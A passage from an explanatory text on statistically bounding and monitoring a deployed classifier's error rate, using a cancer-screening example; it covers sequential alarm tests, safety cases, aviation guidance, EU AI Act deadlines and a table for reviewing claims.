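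Rare errors require very large audits. To bound the share of missed cancers at 5%, an audit needs to include 59 cancers, and the classifier must miss none of them. If 2% of patients have cancer, as in the breast-screening data described earlier, finding 59 cancers means labelling about 2,950 random cases.

When a classifier first goes to a new hospital, there are no deployed cases to audit. The developers can run it there without acting on its answers and label a random sample of the cases. The hospital then becomes a tested condition before anyone relies on the classifier. But the audit covers only the period it sampled, and a scanner update a month later could change the error rate.

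### Alarms that allow continuous checking

One response to such changes is to repeat the audit every week, but false alarms then accumulate. If the error rate stays exactly at the acceptable limit and each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The definition in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) requires that, as long as nothing is wrong,

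$$\Pr(\text{alarm at any time})\le\alpha$$

The team can therefore check after every case and stop whenever it likes.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test for systems that either fail or succeed at each step. Let $p_0$ be the acceptable error rate and $r$ a higher rate that the team wants to detect. The test keeps a score that starts at 1. Each error multiplies the score by $r/p_0$, and each correct answer multiplies it by $(1-r)/(1-p_0)$. The simplest version uses a single value of $r$ and raises an alarm when the score reaches $1/\alpha$. The paper's version combines several values of $r$.

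With a limit of 2%, an $r$ of 5% and an $\alpha$ of 5%, an error multiplies the score by 2.5, a correct answer multiplies it by about 0.97, and the alarm goes off at 20. These multipliers average exactly 1 if the true error rate is 2%, and less if it is lower. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The cases needn't be independent, as long as the chance of an error on each case is at most 2% regardless of earlier results.

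If the error rate is 5% from the start, the test raises the alarm after roughly 200 labelled cases on average, and if it is 10%, after about 50. The test reacts much more slowly after a long period with few errors. After 1,000 labelled cases with a 1% error rate, the score is typically below a billionth, and a jump to 10% then takes almost 400 more labelled cases to detect.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a remedy in which a new test starts at every case and the alarm is raised when any test raises it. False alarms will then happen eventually, but the average wait for the first is at least $1/\alpha$ labelled cases. For an average wait of at least 10,000 cases, each test's score would have to reach 10,000 instead of 20. A jump to 10% would then take about 150 labelled cases to detect, however long the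 classifier had performed well beforehand.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's own test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the deployed error exceeds the upper bound from validation plus a tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the threshold in the running example would be 2.7%. The lower bound must hold at all times simultaneously, so it is looser than a bound for a single audit. The test works when labels arrive late in batches, and one version allows for drift in the error rate.

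In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits classified altered ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the three alterations shown, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. A detector that reacts to any change in the inputs could have raised needless alarms for the other two, blurring the digits and drawing a zigzag across them.

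All of these tests need labels from randomly chosen cases. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces these labels with a second model's estimate of which answers are wrong. Its limit on false alarms holds if the second model wrongly flags correct answers no more often in deployment than in calibration, which was nearly true in the paper's experiments. Even if this assumption holds, the second model may miss errors in a new condition. Another label-free alarm, in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), can react slowly because it cautiously estimates a quantity that is already a cautious estimate of the error.

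### How safety engineers use these methods

Developers of safety-critical systems present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues describe how out-of-distribution (OOD) detection fits into one. The developers first declare the operational design domain, including limits such as the heaviest rain the system should handle. They then set measurable requirements for the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector".

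During operation, the detector runs alongside checks on the sensors and on the model's outputs. The developers decide in advance what the system does when the detector fires, such as calling a human operator or continuing with reduced functions. In the running example, a person has to review 1,250 of every 10,000 cases, so the fallback works only if enough reviewers are available. If the alerts reveal a lasting change, the developers may have to retrain the classifier and revise the safety case.

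The error bound doesn't yet cover an untested condition, even if that condition has been declared part of the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that fails 1% of the time may still cause serious harm.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, concluded that nobody can prove that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. It advised restricting a model's use if the model's operational design domain is not fully known, and listed detecting inputs from outside that domain as an open challenge. Four years later, Hodge and colleagues still found only limited work on verifying out-of-distribution detectors for safety-critical use.

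Aviation has some of the most explicit guidance, including detailed specifications for trustworthy AI proposed by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, report that EASA's current guidelines require developers to show that their data cover the whole operational design domain without critical gaps. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, write that certification guidance calls for monitoring conditions during operation and checking that they match the training distribution. For an error bound, the relevant comparison is with the validation cases rather than the training distribution.

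Developers largely decide how to meet these requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 10* (2026), requires a high-risk AI system's training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting where the system will be used, such as its geography, as far as that purpose requires. Developers must state what they assume the data represent and identify any gaps that prevent compliance.

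Article 10 doesn't define "sufficiently representative" or prescribe a sampling method, a sample size or a maximum error rate. If developers chose the validation cases by hand, the set could therefore cover every relevant group and arguably comply without supporting a bound on the classifier's error. It would probably count as a gap if the set left out a type of hospital that is part of the intended use.

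These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems that fall under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

Most systems on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterward. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. According to the amendment, late technical standards are one reason compliance has been harder than expected.

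### Reviewing a claim

Suppose the developers in the running example summarise their evidence on one page. Their records show that they drew the validation cases at random within each condition and did not use them to choose the classifier. A reviewer could mark the page as follows:

| Sentence in the claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The classifier made 10 errors on 1,000 validation cases, 100 from each of ten conditions." | Supported | The records show the count. |
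| "With 95% confidence, its error rate on an equal mix of these conditions is below 1.7%." | Supported | The sampling meets the requirements of the binomial bound. |
| "The ten conditions are representative of deployment." | Unsupported | The developers picked them, and a tenth of deployed cases come from elsewhere. |
| "The error rate in deployment is therefore below 1.7%." | Unsupported | Validation alone gives 11.5%, and only if the tested conditions are equally common in deployment. |
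| "No held-out condition had an error rate above 30%, so the overall rate is below 4.5%." | Rests on an assumption | The next condition could be worse than all ten. |
| "The detector catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs." | Unsupported | It caught 160 of 200 examples that the developers chose, and other inputs may be harder to catch. |
| "Reviewers have corrected the errors in flagged cases, so the remaining answers are reliable." | Unsupported | Reviewing flagged cases reveals nothing about errors in the others. |
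| "In October, the classifier made 14 errors on 1,000 random deployed cases, so with 95% confidence its error rate that month was below 2.2%." | Supported | The audit sampled the whole deployment, and the developers fixed its size in advance. |
| "The error rate will stay below 2.2%." | Rests on an assumption | The mix of cases, or the cases within a condition, may change. |
| "The classifier is ready for use in any new hospital." | Unsupported | A new hospital has supplied no labelled cases. |

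If an error rate of 2.2% is acceptable, the October audit is a good reason to keep using the classifier where it already runs, while running a sequential test on a random sample of new cases. A new hospital should first run the classifier without acting on its answers. If a single missed case could be fatal, the reviewer should ask for a separate bound on missed cases, because the 14 errors could all be false alarms or all be missed cases.
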